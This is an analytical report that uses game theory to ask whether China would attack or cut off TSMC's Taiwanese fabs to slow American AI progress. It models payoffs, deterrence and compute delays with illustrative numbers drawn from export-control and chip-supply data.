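# Would a Rival Attack TSMC? Game Theory of a Chip Chokepoint in the AI Race

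## TSMC, the AI race and the strategic question

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a contract chipmaker based in Hsinchu, Taiwan. It makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, including nearly all the processors American companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). China claims Taiwan as its territory and has threatened to take it by force. China is also the main competitor of the United States in AI, and since 2022 American export controls have largely kept China from getting the best AI chips.

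If the United States seemed about to pull far ahead in AI, might China do better by destroying TSMC's factories, or cutting them off from the world, than by leaving them alone? This is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### What a foundry does, and why AI companies need this one

A foundry makes chips that other companies design. TSMC became the first company to do only that in 1987, and according to its *Company Profile*, it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. This arrangement exists because a factory for advanced chips (a "fab") costs many billions of dollars. Design companies avoid that cost by using a foundry, which can spread it over hundreds of customers.

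Nvidia sells about 90% of AI chips but owns no fab. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in November 2025, "No TSMC, no Nvidia." In early 2026 Domino Theory, a news site that covers Taiwan, listed other American companies that depend on TSMC: AMD for its AI processors, Google for the last three generations of its TPU, and Amazon for its Trainium 3. OpenAI has since turned to TSMC for its first in-house chip, as Sherry Hsiao noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026). So a company that designs its own chip to rely less on Nvidia still has to wait for capacity at the same fabs.

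Customers stay with TSMC partly because it can manufacture precisely at high volume. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing with a length in nanometres (7, 5, 3, 2). These lengths no longer correspond to any particular part of the chip, but a smaller number means more computing for the same area and power. Making millions of advanced chips requires a high yield, the fraction of chips on each silicon wafer that work. Samsung, the second-largest foundry, was still trying to raise the yield of its 2-nanometre process in autumn 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026).

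Customers also depend on TSMC for packaging. An AI processor needs stacks of fast memory beside it, and TSMC joins the two in a process it calls CoWoS. Tom's Hardware, in *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*, attributed the company's lead to its leading-edge volume and packaging, along with higher prices. A customer who wanted to leave would have to replace both the leading-edge production and the packaging, while TSMC's 3-nanometre lines are full and its competitors have little to offer at the same level. That makes TSMC a chokepoint supplier, a producer whose output others need and cannot soon replace.

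AI now dominates TSMC's business as well. High-performance computing, a category somewhat broader than AI, brought in 68% of the company's $46.7 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* in Market Business News.

### How much of the supply is in Taiwan

Published figures for TSMC's market share range from 44% to 97%, mostly because they measure different things. Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share of the foundry market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier, with Samsung at 6% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, at 5%. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), from the research firm IDC, forecasts only 44% for the year because IDC's market also includes companies that manufacture their own designs. Neither figure is a good guide to TSMC's role in AI, since both count Nvidia's processors together with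 cheap chips for cars and household electronics.

Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, which compute rather than store data, is more relevant. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* puts it at about 90%. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it at 97% in a speech at Davos in January 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News's *Taiwan chip dominance biggest threat to world economy, says Bessent*. World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* says this slightly overstates industry estimates. The share also depends heavily on how "advanced" is defined. In an older count that van Gerven reported in *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, Taiwan had 68% of world capacity at 16/14 nanometres and below, but 80% for processes that use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns.

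A model of the decision needs a slightly different number from these, the dependence share *s*, which is the fraction of the leader's *new* chip supply that would disappear along with the chokepoint. Chips already running in American data centres would keep running. For AI chips, 90% is a reasonable first guess. It may be low, because most of the chips from TSMC's new plants in Arizona still go back to Taiwan for packaging.

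### The export controls

The US government began to restrict exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia and others need a licence to sell AI chips to Chinese buyers. The rules also cover the tools for making such chips, so that China cannot simply build its own. In 2023 the Commerce Department closed loopholes in both sets of controls. It aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make high-end chips that matter for military advantage, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained in *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023).

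The restrictions on chipmaking tools have the greatest effect. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes EUV machines, and the Dutch authorities, under American pressure, have largely blocked their export to China. Without them, SMIC cannot get consistently high yields below 7 nanometres. Domino Theory estimates that China produced about 160,000 AI chips in 2025, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's most advanced processors, compared with about 4 million designed by American companies. Most of those 4 million were made in Taiwan, so the American lead depends on Taiwanese factories.

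The United States loosened its controls on finished chips in 2026, then tightened them again. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a path for Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip though not its best. According to Domino Theory, sales to China could not exceed half the American volume, and every shipment had to pass through a US testing laboratory. In November the government introduced the rules that Singh described in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. They require companies in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries to get a licence for advanced chips, and they extend the controls to overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Singh cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that such rentals could supply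 a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

Chinese regulators, like American ones, have been reducing Chinese companies' use of advanced foreign-made chips. They have discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips that remain legal, and Hsiao reports that they are weighing a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. As a result, the Chinese AI industry is becoming less dependent on TSMC, while the American one still cannot do without it. The technology analyst Ben Thompson infers that if China is shut out of TSMC, it has less reason to leave it intact.

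### China's claim to Taiwan

China's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC or the AI race. In 1949 the Communist Party took mainland China, and the losing side of the civil war retreated to Taiwan. The government in Beijing has regarded the island as its territory ever since, but has never governed it. Taiwan is now a democracy with its own armed forces.

Chinese military pressure on Taiwan has grown in recent years. Telegraph India reported that Taiwan's defence ministry counted 79 Chinese warplanes near the island over four days in June 2026, while the heads of the world's chip companies were in Taipei for the Computex trade fair. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had told Donald Trump in Beijing that "the Taiwan question" was the most important issue between their countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict.

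### The question, stated exactly

In this report, the leader is the state that is ahead in AI and relies on TSMC (the United States), and the rival is the state that is behind and could attack TSMC (China). Would destroying or cutting off TSMC ever be the rival's best response to falling behind in AI?

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. If a driver knows that everyone else will take the motorway, for example, the best response is to take the back road. A best response can still turn out badly, because it only has to beat the alternatives. An attack that ruined China's export trade could be a best response if Chinese leaders believed that every alternative was worse. Those alternatives include doing nothing, building up China's own chip industry, renting computing power abroad, copying American models and bargaining.

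A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about. When the outcome is uncertain, each possible payoff is weighted by its probability. Suppose carrying an umbrella is a nuisance of size 1 and getting soaked is a nuisance of size 10. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected nuisance of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so carrying it is better. In the same way, a small chance of nuclear war can outweigh a large chance of slowing a competitor.

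### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Chinese leaders could have three quite different goals in attacking Taiwan, and their goal determines what counts as a payoff.

Beijing could want to deny TSMC's chips to the leader in the AI race. This would work even if the factories were destroyed and China gained no processors, as long as American companies stopped getting new ones. There is little direct evidence that anyone there thinks this way. The day after Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, the Chinese Embassy posted on X that a Chinese satellite system had the Hsinchu science park, TSMC's home, in view. Domino Theory reads the post as a hint about what would be at stake if export controls continued. That may be right, but the post's stated audience was Taiwanese "separatist forces", and one ambiguous post is weak evidence.

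Capturing the factories is a different aim, because they would have to stay intact and working. In May 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a think tank under China's state planning commission, publicly argued that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions. But a fab depends on foreign engineers and on steady supplies and software updates from Western equipment makers, and it would lose all of these once fighting began. Domino Theory concludes that seizing TSMC would amount to destroying it. Hsiao adds that a government planning to take over TSMC's production would hardly be preparing its own companies to do without it.

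That last argument is a good one against capture, but not against denial. A country that no longer depends on TSMC loses less if the fabs stop producing, so the same policy that makes seizure look unlikely also weakens a deterrent to destroying them.

China could also go to war for unification itself. Hsiao argues that Beijing wants Taiwan regardless of any economic benefit, and that Xi has tied his personal legacy to unification. A war for that purpose might well wreck the fabs, but this would be an unwelcome side effect for a government that hoped to rule the island afterwards.

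The two aims lead to different predictions. If denial is the motive, the danger should rise as the American lead grows and fall as *s* falls. If unification is the motive, the timing should follow Taiwanese politics and the military balance, and moving every fab to the United States would not change the motive. Leaders can also hold both aims at once. A government that already wanted the island might see damage to American AI as an added benefit, which might tip a close decision. The AI race could therefore matter even if it would never start a war by itself, and assessing the risk requires estimating how much it adds to the existing motive.

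### Moves, timing and deterrence

The leader moves both before the rival (by setting export controls, say) and after it (by retaliating, or not). Game theorists analyze such sequences by backward induction, which means working out what the last player would do, then using that to work out the move before. Suppose a parent tells a teenager that the family holiday is off unless the bedroom is tidy by Friday. The teenager is sure that the parent, who has already paid for the flights, will go anyway, and so leaves the bedroom as it is. Chinese leaders would have to reason the same way about an American threat to fight for Taiwan, asking what a president would really do on the day after an attack, with the fabs already gone.

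A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems about to happen, while a preventive attack is meant to stop an unfavourable shift in power that the attacker expects later. An attack on TSMC over AI would be preventive, since nobody supposes that the United States is about to invade China. The distinction could blur if Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was weeks away from a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it impose its will on other states and keep that position, and that it intended to use this advantage at once.

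Deterrence means persuading a potential attacker not to attack. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker afterwards, while deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to achieve its purpose. A city that wants cars off the pavement can fine the drivers, which is punishment, or put up bollards, which is denial. (Denial in this sense is something defenders do to an attacker's plan, and is separate from the rival's aim of denying chips to the leader.) In the case of Taiwan, sanctions and military retaliation are punishment. So is part of the "silicon shield", the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it because an attack would hurt China and give others reason to defend the island. Strong defences on the island are a form of denial. Fabs elsewhere are a less obvious form, because if the leader could get its chips from another country, destroying the fabs in Taiwan would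 no longer stop it.

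## The basic model: when attacking is the rival's best response

### Thompson's argument

In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025), Ben Thompson argued that American success in AI could push China towards attacking Taiwan. In his view, China had reason to leave Taiwan alone because it needed TSMC's chips and grew stronger relative to Taiwan and the United States every year it waited. But export controls were already reducing its need for TSMC. If the United States also looked likely to build AI that mattered in war, and China could not get the chips to match it, waiting would no longer favour China. China would then do better to attack sooner, particularly since the chips behind that AI came from Taiwan.

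Thompson put this more starkly in January 2026, just after Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, Thompson wrote that the cases differ because American AI depends on factories in Taiwan, which Chinese missiles could destroy without an invasion. If the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, he argued, China's "optimal strategy" would change to removing TSMC. In a later interview with the talk show TBPN, he said that bombing TSMC would become optimal "even with all the cost".

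Thompson was making a prediction, and he would rather make China dependent on TSMC again so that an attack never becomes attractive. But "even with all the cost" can't be right however large China's losses would be. Bombing TSMC stops being worthwhile at some level of loss, which depends on how much China fears American AI and how much the attack would achieve.

### A game with two moves

The simplest game that captures the argument has two players who move once each. The leader either presses for a decisive lead in AI or holds back. If the leader presses, the rival sees this and either attacks TSMC or waits. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, an article in the Journal of Chinese Political Science, uses such games to show how American chip controls force difficult trade-offs on China. The order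 of moves stays the same when one of China's possible replies is military.

The rival's choice depends on four quantities:

- p₀ is the chance that the leader gets a decisive capability if the rival waits.
- p₁ is the chance that the leader gets it anyway after an attack.
- V is the rival's loss if the leader gets it first.
- K is the expected net cost to the rival of attacking.

If the rival waits, its expected loss is p₀V. If it attacks, its expected loss is p₁V plus the cost K. Attacking is the best response when p₁V + K is smaller than p₀V, which rearranges to

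(p₀ − p₁)V > K.

The left side is the benefit of the attack, which is how much it reduces the chance of the bad outcome multiplied by how bad that outcome is. A homeowner deciding whether to buy a flood barrier makes the same calculation. If the barrier cuts the chance of a flood from 40% to 15%, it is worth buying when it costs less than a quarter of the damage a flood would do.

Suppose, for illustration, that p₀ = 0.40, p₁ = 0.15 and V = 100. The benefit of attacking is (0.40 − 0.15) × 100 = 25, so the rival attacks if K is 20 and waits if K is 30. The units are arbitrary, since multiplying both V and K by ten would not change the rival's decision.

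| Illustrative payoffs to the rival | K = 20 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | −40 | −40 |
| Attacking | −15 − 20 = −35 | −15 − 30 = −45 |
| Best response | Attack | Wait |
| Threshold V* | 80 | 120 |

Dividing both sides of the inequality by p₀ − p₁ gives the threshold in the last row, V* = K/(p₀ − p₁). The rival attacks when V, the value it places on the loss, exceeds this threshold, which is 80 at K = 20 and 120 at K = 30.

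In the case where the rival attacks, its expected payoff is still −35, because it suffers losses from the war and the leader still has a 15% chance of getting the capability.

### Why the difference between p₀ and p₁ matters

A high p₀ is not enough to make an attack worthwhile. Suppose the rival is almost certain to lose the race whatever it does, with p₀ = 0.95 and p₁ = 0.90. It is more likely to lose than in the base example, but it has much less reason to attack, because attacking lowers its chance of losing by only 0.05. At K = 20 the threshold is 400, five times as high as before.

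This is a problem for Thompson's January 2026 version. If the United States already *has* the decisive AI, destroying the fabs may come too late. The chips in American data centres would keep running, so p₁ would be close to p₀. A country with an unassailable military advantage could also retaliate effectively, which raises K. Thompson could reply, perhaps correctly, that such an advantage would not last without a steady supply of new chips. But the incentive to attack is probably strongest while the capability is still some way off and the leader needs a lot of chips to reach it, so his February 2025 version, about the *prospect* of such AI, is better.

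*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) contains the closest published model, but it leaves this problem out. In its game, State A will gain a decisive strategic advantage unless State B first fights a preventive war, which always stops A. B loses c by fighting. If B doesn't fight and A turns out to be aggressive, B loses a larger amount, V_B. B therefore always fights if it is sure that A is aggressive. In the notation above, p₀ is 1 and p₁ is 0, so the attack inequality becomes V > K. In the TSMC case, by contrast, the United States might fail to get the capability even if China did nothing, or might get it even after losing the fabs.

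*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar threshold for a nuclear first strike: a fixed cost plus the expected cost of war if the strike fails, all divided by the chance that the strike succeeds. As with V*, the threshold rises if war is costlier or the strike is less likely to succeed. The paper contrasts this with the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. In that race, it finds that the threshold for deploying a dangerous system does not depend on how bad a disaster would be, because a player cannot make the disaster less likely by waiting. Attacking TSMC is more like the nuclear case because China can avoid the costs of a war by not starting one, so raising those costs can deter it.

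### What the attack would cost

K combines several things that a government would have to weigh together:

K = W + R + L − G.

W is what the rival loses from the war itself, including the trade that the war would stop. R is the expected damage from retaliation, which could range from sanctions to a wider war. L is the value of the Taiwanese chips that the rival, like everyone else, would lose. G is the political gain, mainly progress towards unification, and has a minus sign because it offsets the losses.

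G depends heavily on the kind of attack. Thompson's missiles require no invasion, but they would not put Taiwan under Beijing's rule either. G is the change that an attack makes to China's prospects of governing the island, multiplied by how much Chinese leaders value governing it. A strike that wrecked Taiwan's most important industry but left its government in place could easily worsen those prospects, which would make G negative and K larger. A successful invasion could make G very large, but it would also mean more fighting and probably more retaliation. K therefore varies with the kind of attack, and it would be a mistake to combine the limited fighting of a missile strike with the political gain of a conquest.

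An attack might also bring China an economic gain, according to the analyst Claus Assholm, whose argument appears in Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC*. He puts Taiwan at 22% of world chip capacity, South Korea at 28% and China at 12%. If a war stopped production in both Taiwan and South Korea, he suggests, China's share would jump to about a third and it would become the largest chipmaker. On his own figures, the share would be 12 out of the remaining 50, or about a quarter. If only Taiwan stopped producing, China's share would rise to about 15%. That gain is small, and China would hold its larger share of a smaller industry during a world economic crisis, so the gain would probably matter little compared with W and R.

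### Hsiao's objection: Beijing wanted Taiwan anyway

Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in September 2026 that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance less for Beijing than for Washington. The Communist Party regarded the island as essential to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" long before large language models became a concern. If Hsiao is right, Thompson may be attributing a possible war to the wrong motive.

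In the model, Hsiao's point is about G, not V. Suppose, again only for illustration, that W = 12, R = 15 and L = 8, so the rival would lose 35 from an attack before counting any political gain. If G is 5, K is 30 and the rival waits. If G is 15, K is 20 and the rival attacks. These are the same two cases as in the table, but here they differ only in how much an attack would advance unification.

The same numbers show when AI would make the difference. Slowing American AI is worth 25 to the rival in this example.

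- If G is below 10, the rival waits, with or without an AI race.
- If G is between 10 and 35, the rival attacks because of the AI race, and would otherwise have waited.
- If G is above 35, the rival attacks even if it cares nothing about AI.

Hsiao and Thompson can therefore both be right, Hsiao about what Beijing wants and Thompson about what might tip its decision. In the middle range, the AI motive no longer has to justify a war by itself.

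China has not attacked, which suggests that the gains from unification alone have not yet outweighed the expected losses from an attack. This is consistent with an American intelligence assessment, quoted in April 2026 in The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification. But this evidence is about invasion rather than a strike on the fabs, and a government may also wait because it expects a better opportunity later. We therefore cannot tell from this evidence whether G is now close to the upper limit or far below it.

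China's preparations to do without TSMC affect L instead. When G is 5, the rival waits because K is 30 and the benefit of attacking is only 25. If L then falls from 8 to 2, K falls to 24 and the rival attacks, even though its desire for Taiwan and its fear of American AI have not grown.

### When the leader would hold back

The leader decides first, so it has to predict what the rival will do. Suppose, again for illustration, that a decisive capability is worth 100 to the leader, that it would lose 60 from an attack through lost chips and war damage, and that holding back is worth 10 because it would keep a modest lead.

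If K is 30, the leader can expect the rival to wait. Pressing ahead is worth 0.40 × 100 = 40, more than the 10 from holding back, so the leader presses ahead. If K is 20, the leader can expect an attack. Pressing ahead is then worth 0.15 × 100 − 60 = −45, so the leader holds back.

In the model, when attacking has few enough drawbacks to be the rival's best response, the leader anticipates the attack and gives way, so no attack takes place. Peace between the two countries could therefore mean that China does not want to attack, or that the United States is already restraining itself to avoid an attack. The second explanation does not seem to fit American AI companies at the moment.

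The leader can also hold back without stopping. With K = 20 and V = 100, the rival prefers waiting as long as p₀ − p₁ is below 0.20. If p₁ stays at 0.15, the leader could push ahead until p₀ was just under 0.35. That would be worth almost 35 to the leader, not much less than the 40 it would get if nobody could attack. But the rival would have to observe the slowdown and believe it, and it isn't obvious how anyone could show that a 40% chance had fallen to 34%.

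In this game, an attack happens when the leader prefers to press even though it expects one, which requires the attack to do the leader little harm. If the leader lost 4 instead of 60, pressing would be worth 15 − 4 = 11, slightly more than holding back. Outside the game, war could also start through a misjudgment, which seems easier to imagine. The leader might think K is 30 when it is really 20, and press because it expects the rival to tolerate the pressure. If G is large enough for the rival to want a war anyway, restraint over AI will not prevent one.

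The leader may have its own reasons for caution. A RAND report treats the choice to accelerate towards AGI as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause, and it allows the costs to exceed the benefits of winning. If American leaders came to think they might lose control of what they were building, the value of 100 would be too high, and they might hold back even without a threat to TSMC.

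### What Thompson has to assume

Thompson's conclusion follows from his premises, but he needs several premises that he does not spell out.

The basic model treats China as one rational decision-maker that weighs gains and losses. In practice Xi, other party leaders and the armed forces may want different things, and any of them may be badly informed. The United States is even less of a single player, since private companies make most of the decisions about how fast to develop AI. Patell and Guest think this matters less than it seems, partly because a foreign government may not distinguish between American companies and the American government. They cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, the lab behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. If Chinese leaders think this way, they could see an American company's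 decision as a move by Washington.

He also assumes that China knows what it stands to lose. Patell and Guest list three things that an adversary might doubt: whether AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage at all, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. Such doubts quickly weaken the case for attacking. Suppose Chinese leaders see only a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and the base numbers assume that it is. Then p₀ and p₁ both halve, to 0.20 and 0.075, and the benefit of attacking falls from 25 to 12.5. If they also see only a 50% chance that the United States would abuse its position, and would lose little if it didn't, V halves as well and the benefit falls to about 6. Attacking would then not be worthwhile at either K = 20 or K = 30. Chinese leaders could also err in the other direction,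 and they would act on the V they believe in even if it were far too high.

The attack also has to work. Thompson is surely right that missiles could stop production at a fab, but that would not necessarily stop American AI. If the leader could make good use of the chips it already had, p₁ might be 0.30 instead of 0.15. The benefit of attacking would then be only 10, and the threshold at K = 20 would rise from 80 to 200. A confident phrase like "taking TSMC off the board" perhaps makes p₁ easier to overlook than any other number in the model.

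Finally, China must have no better way to slow the leader down. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of sabotage that begins with cyberattacks and the poisoning of AI models, and reaches data centres and chip supply chains only in more extreme cases. Suppose, for illustration, that covert sabotage would cut p₀ from 0.40 to 0.30 at a cost of 2. Its benefit would be 10, leaving China 8 better off than if it waited. An attack on TSMC with K = 20 would leave China only 5 better off. Sabotage would therefore be the best response, even though its benefit is less than half that of the attack. The attack inequality is necessary but not sufficient, because it compares an attack only with waiting.

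The model also simplifies by giving each side only one move. Real governments can wait this year and reconsider next year, and Thompson's original argument was largely about timing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes a series of games instead, and finds that dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. A single-move game cannot include this buildup. We can use it to determine whether attacking would be better than waiting at a given moment, if waiting meant permanently giving up the option to attack.

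### The same model with the roles reversed

The inequality also applies to an American attack on China. If China seemed about to reach AGI first, V would be what the United States would lose from a Chinese lead, and K would be what it would lose by attacking a nuclear-armed country. The target would be different, because Chinese AI relies far less on TSMC than American AI does. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Insane Proposal", 2026), a German news report, describes an American expert's suggestion of targeted military strikes on Chinese data centres to prevent a breakthrough to superintelligent AI. This is Thompson's argument with the United States as the attacker and data centres as the target instead of fabs.

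The attacker could also be the country that is ahead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. In the model, this could be because a state that already had AGI might expect to win more easily and suffer less retaliation, which would make its K lower than that of a state trying to catch up.

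If Chinese leaders thought that an American monopoly would lead to American strikes on their data centres, they would have to count those strikes as part of V, which would strengthen the case for attacking TSMC before the monopoly existed.

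## How the loss of the factories would slow each side

An attack on TSMC would stop most new AI chips from reaching American data centres, but the chips already there would keep working. The leader's chance of getting a decisive capability is p₀ without an attack and p₁ with one. The difference between them therefore depends on how much more computing power the leader needs.

### Installed chips and new ones

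An attack on TSMC would cut off most of the supply of new AI chips, but it would not reduce the stock each side already has.

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's installed computing power starts at 100 and doubles every year. After *t* years it would be 100 × 2^t, of which 100 × (2^t − 1) is new. Now suppose an attack removes 90% of these additions, so the dependence share *s* is 0.9. The leader keeps a tenth of them, and its stock becomes

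100 + 10 × (2^t − 1) = 90 + 10 × 2^t.

A capability that needs 120 units would then arrive after 1.58 years instead of 0.26. One that needs 400 would arrive after 4.95 years instead of 2, if nobody rebuilt anything. More demanding capabilities would be delayed longer, but in this example the delay never exceeds 3.32 years, because the surviving tenth grows tenfold in that time.

A delay helps the rival only if it can use the time. Suppose China expects to catch up in three years. By then the leader would have 800 units without an attack and 170 with one. If the capability requires fewer than 170 units, the leader gets it in time despite the attack. If it requires more than 800, the leader is too late even without an attack. The attack changes the outcome only if the requirement lies between 170 and 800, so p₀ − p₁ is the probability that it does. If Chinese analysts saw a 15% chance that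 the requirement was below 170 and a 25% chance that it was between 170 and 800, p₀ would be 0.40 and p₁ would be 0.15, as in the basic model.

If the attack also slowed Chinese AI so much that the rival needed four years to catch up instead of three, the leader would have 250 units by then, and p₁ would be higher.

The real stock is growing faster than in this example. AI computing power is usually measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The world's AI chips had passed 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, expects Nvidia alone to ship another 23 million during 2026. An attack that January could therefore have cut off more AI computing power within a year than existed at the time.

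### What would shorten or lengthen the delay

The figure of 4.95 years is based on the generous assumption that the surviving producers double their output every year. If they kept supplying chips at the same rate as when the attack came, the leader would need 2.9 years to reach 120 units and 43 years to reach 400. The leader would build a fab rather than wait 43 years, but the figure shows how much the delay depends on the surviving producers.

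The main alternatives to TSMC are Samsung and Intel. Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that Samsung is investing about $45 billion in two Texas factories and that Nvidia has agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. But neither company could easily take over TSMC's orders, because each foundry tunes its chemicals and equipment to its own process. Ben Thompson notes in Stratechery that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years. The Straits Times judged in April 2026 that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had no viable alternative at the scale they need. In an emergency, these companies would presumably accept slower chips, which makes Intel more useful than it looks in peacetime. A regional war might also disrupt Samsung's factories in South Korea.

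Rebuilding would take time as well. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a new fab takes two to three years, and that is with TSMC's engineers and suppliers in place. If the leader's stock started doubling again after three years, it would reach 400 units after 4.23 years, only about nine months sooner than with no rebuilding. China could also obstruct the work. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that go to American chipmakers, and about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips.

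Better algorithms could shorten the delay far more. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. If the computing power a capability needs halves every year, a much more cautious assumption, the capability that needs 400 units today would arrive after 1 year without an attack and 1.71 years with one. The delay would be about eight months instead of three years. This estimate may be too optimistic for the leader, because Epoch's figure is for running models, not training better ones, and researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

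| Illustrative years until the leader has enough computing power | Needs 120 today | Needs 400 today |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.26 | 2.00 |
| Attack, nothing rebuilt | 1.58 | 4.95 |
| Attack, doubling resumes after three years | 1.58 | 4.23 |
| Attack, surviving supply never grows | 2.9 | 43 |
| No attack, requirement halves every year | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Attack, requirement halves every year | 0.24 | 1.71 |

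The leader could also move chips from commercial use to the effort to build the decisive capability. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the effort's share of the leader's chips rose from a quarter before the attack to half afterwards, it would gain as much computing power as from a normal year's growth. But the leader could do this only once or twice, and its companies would lose the revenue that pays for AI.

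Chip wear helps the rival. If a tenth of the leader's chips failed each year, the 10 units that still arrived in the first year would only replace those that failed.

### What China makes for itself

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC manufactures them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of these chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The chips are weak, so they amount to only 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also put the share at 4% for 2026, even though it assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips.

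Huawei expects AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. It still can't fill its orders, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory, and that more than a quarter depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled in earlier. That supply should run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

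Some people in the industry are more hopeful. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told investors that Chinese chips are only two years behind American ones and that production capacity is the only real constraint until 2028. The Taiwanese news report *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* ("Huawei Fights Back"), from 聯合新聞網, quotes Liang and describes a plan by Chinese chipmakers to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month to more than 500,000 by 2030. Even if they succeed, a wafer from SMIC yields fewer good chips than one from TSMC, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to fit only about half as many transistors into the same area.

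Much of the computing power China already has came from TSMC. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, revealed TSMC silicon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 amount to about 660,000 H100 equivalents, roughly a third of China's total. TSMC probably made most of those too, since it makes Nvidia's processors.

Some Chinese designers of AI chips were still placing new orders for TSMC's 7-nanometre process until American rules changed in November 2026. TSMC then stopped their orders at 16 nanometres and below unless they obtained US licences, according to The Standard's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Most leading AI chips need 7 nanometres or less, so this closed one of the last legal routes to such chips.

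The Chinese government may close the same route from its own side. The proposed ban on foreign foundries covers Samsung as well as TSMC, according to Xataka's *China va a hacer todo lo posible por ganar la carrera*, which cites the Financial Times. The ban was still under consultation, and it would push more orders onto SMIC, which cannot meet current demand. In October China published a draft export-control list that covers AI chip designs, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. If sending a design to Taiwan for manufacture counted as exporting it, the list could have a similar effect to the ban.

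### Would American AI lose more than Chinese AI?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if China invaded Taiwan, Western countries would lose far more of their capacity to build and use AI than China would. It adds that this could reverse the West's advantage in chips and give China a decisive advantage in AI. The 2026 figures support the claim about losses much better than the claim about a reversal.

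If an attack removed 90% of Nvidia's 23 million H100 equivalents, the West would lose nearly 21 million in a year. Huawei produces less than a million in total and gets most of its new chips from SMIC. China would also lose smuggled Nvidia chips and part of the computing power it rents abroad, so its proportional loss would be substantial, though probably smaller than the West's.

Yet the West would stay ahead if Nvidia kept a tenth of its output, which is 2.3 million H100 equivalents, more than two and a half times what Huawei makes. Huawei would supply more new computing power than Nvidia after an attack only if *s* were above 96%. That is possible, because *s* could be close to 100% if the chips from TSMC's Arizona plants still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. In that case, a packaging plant in the United States might matter more than another fab.

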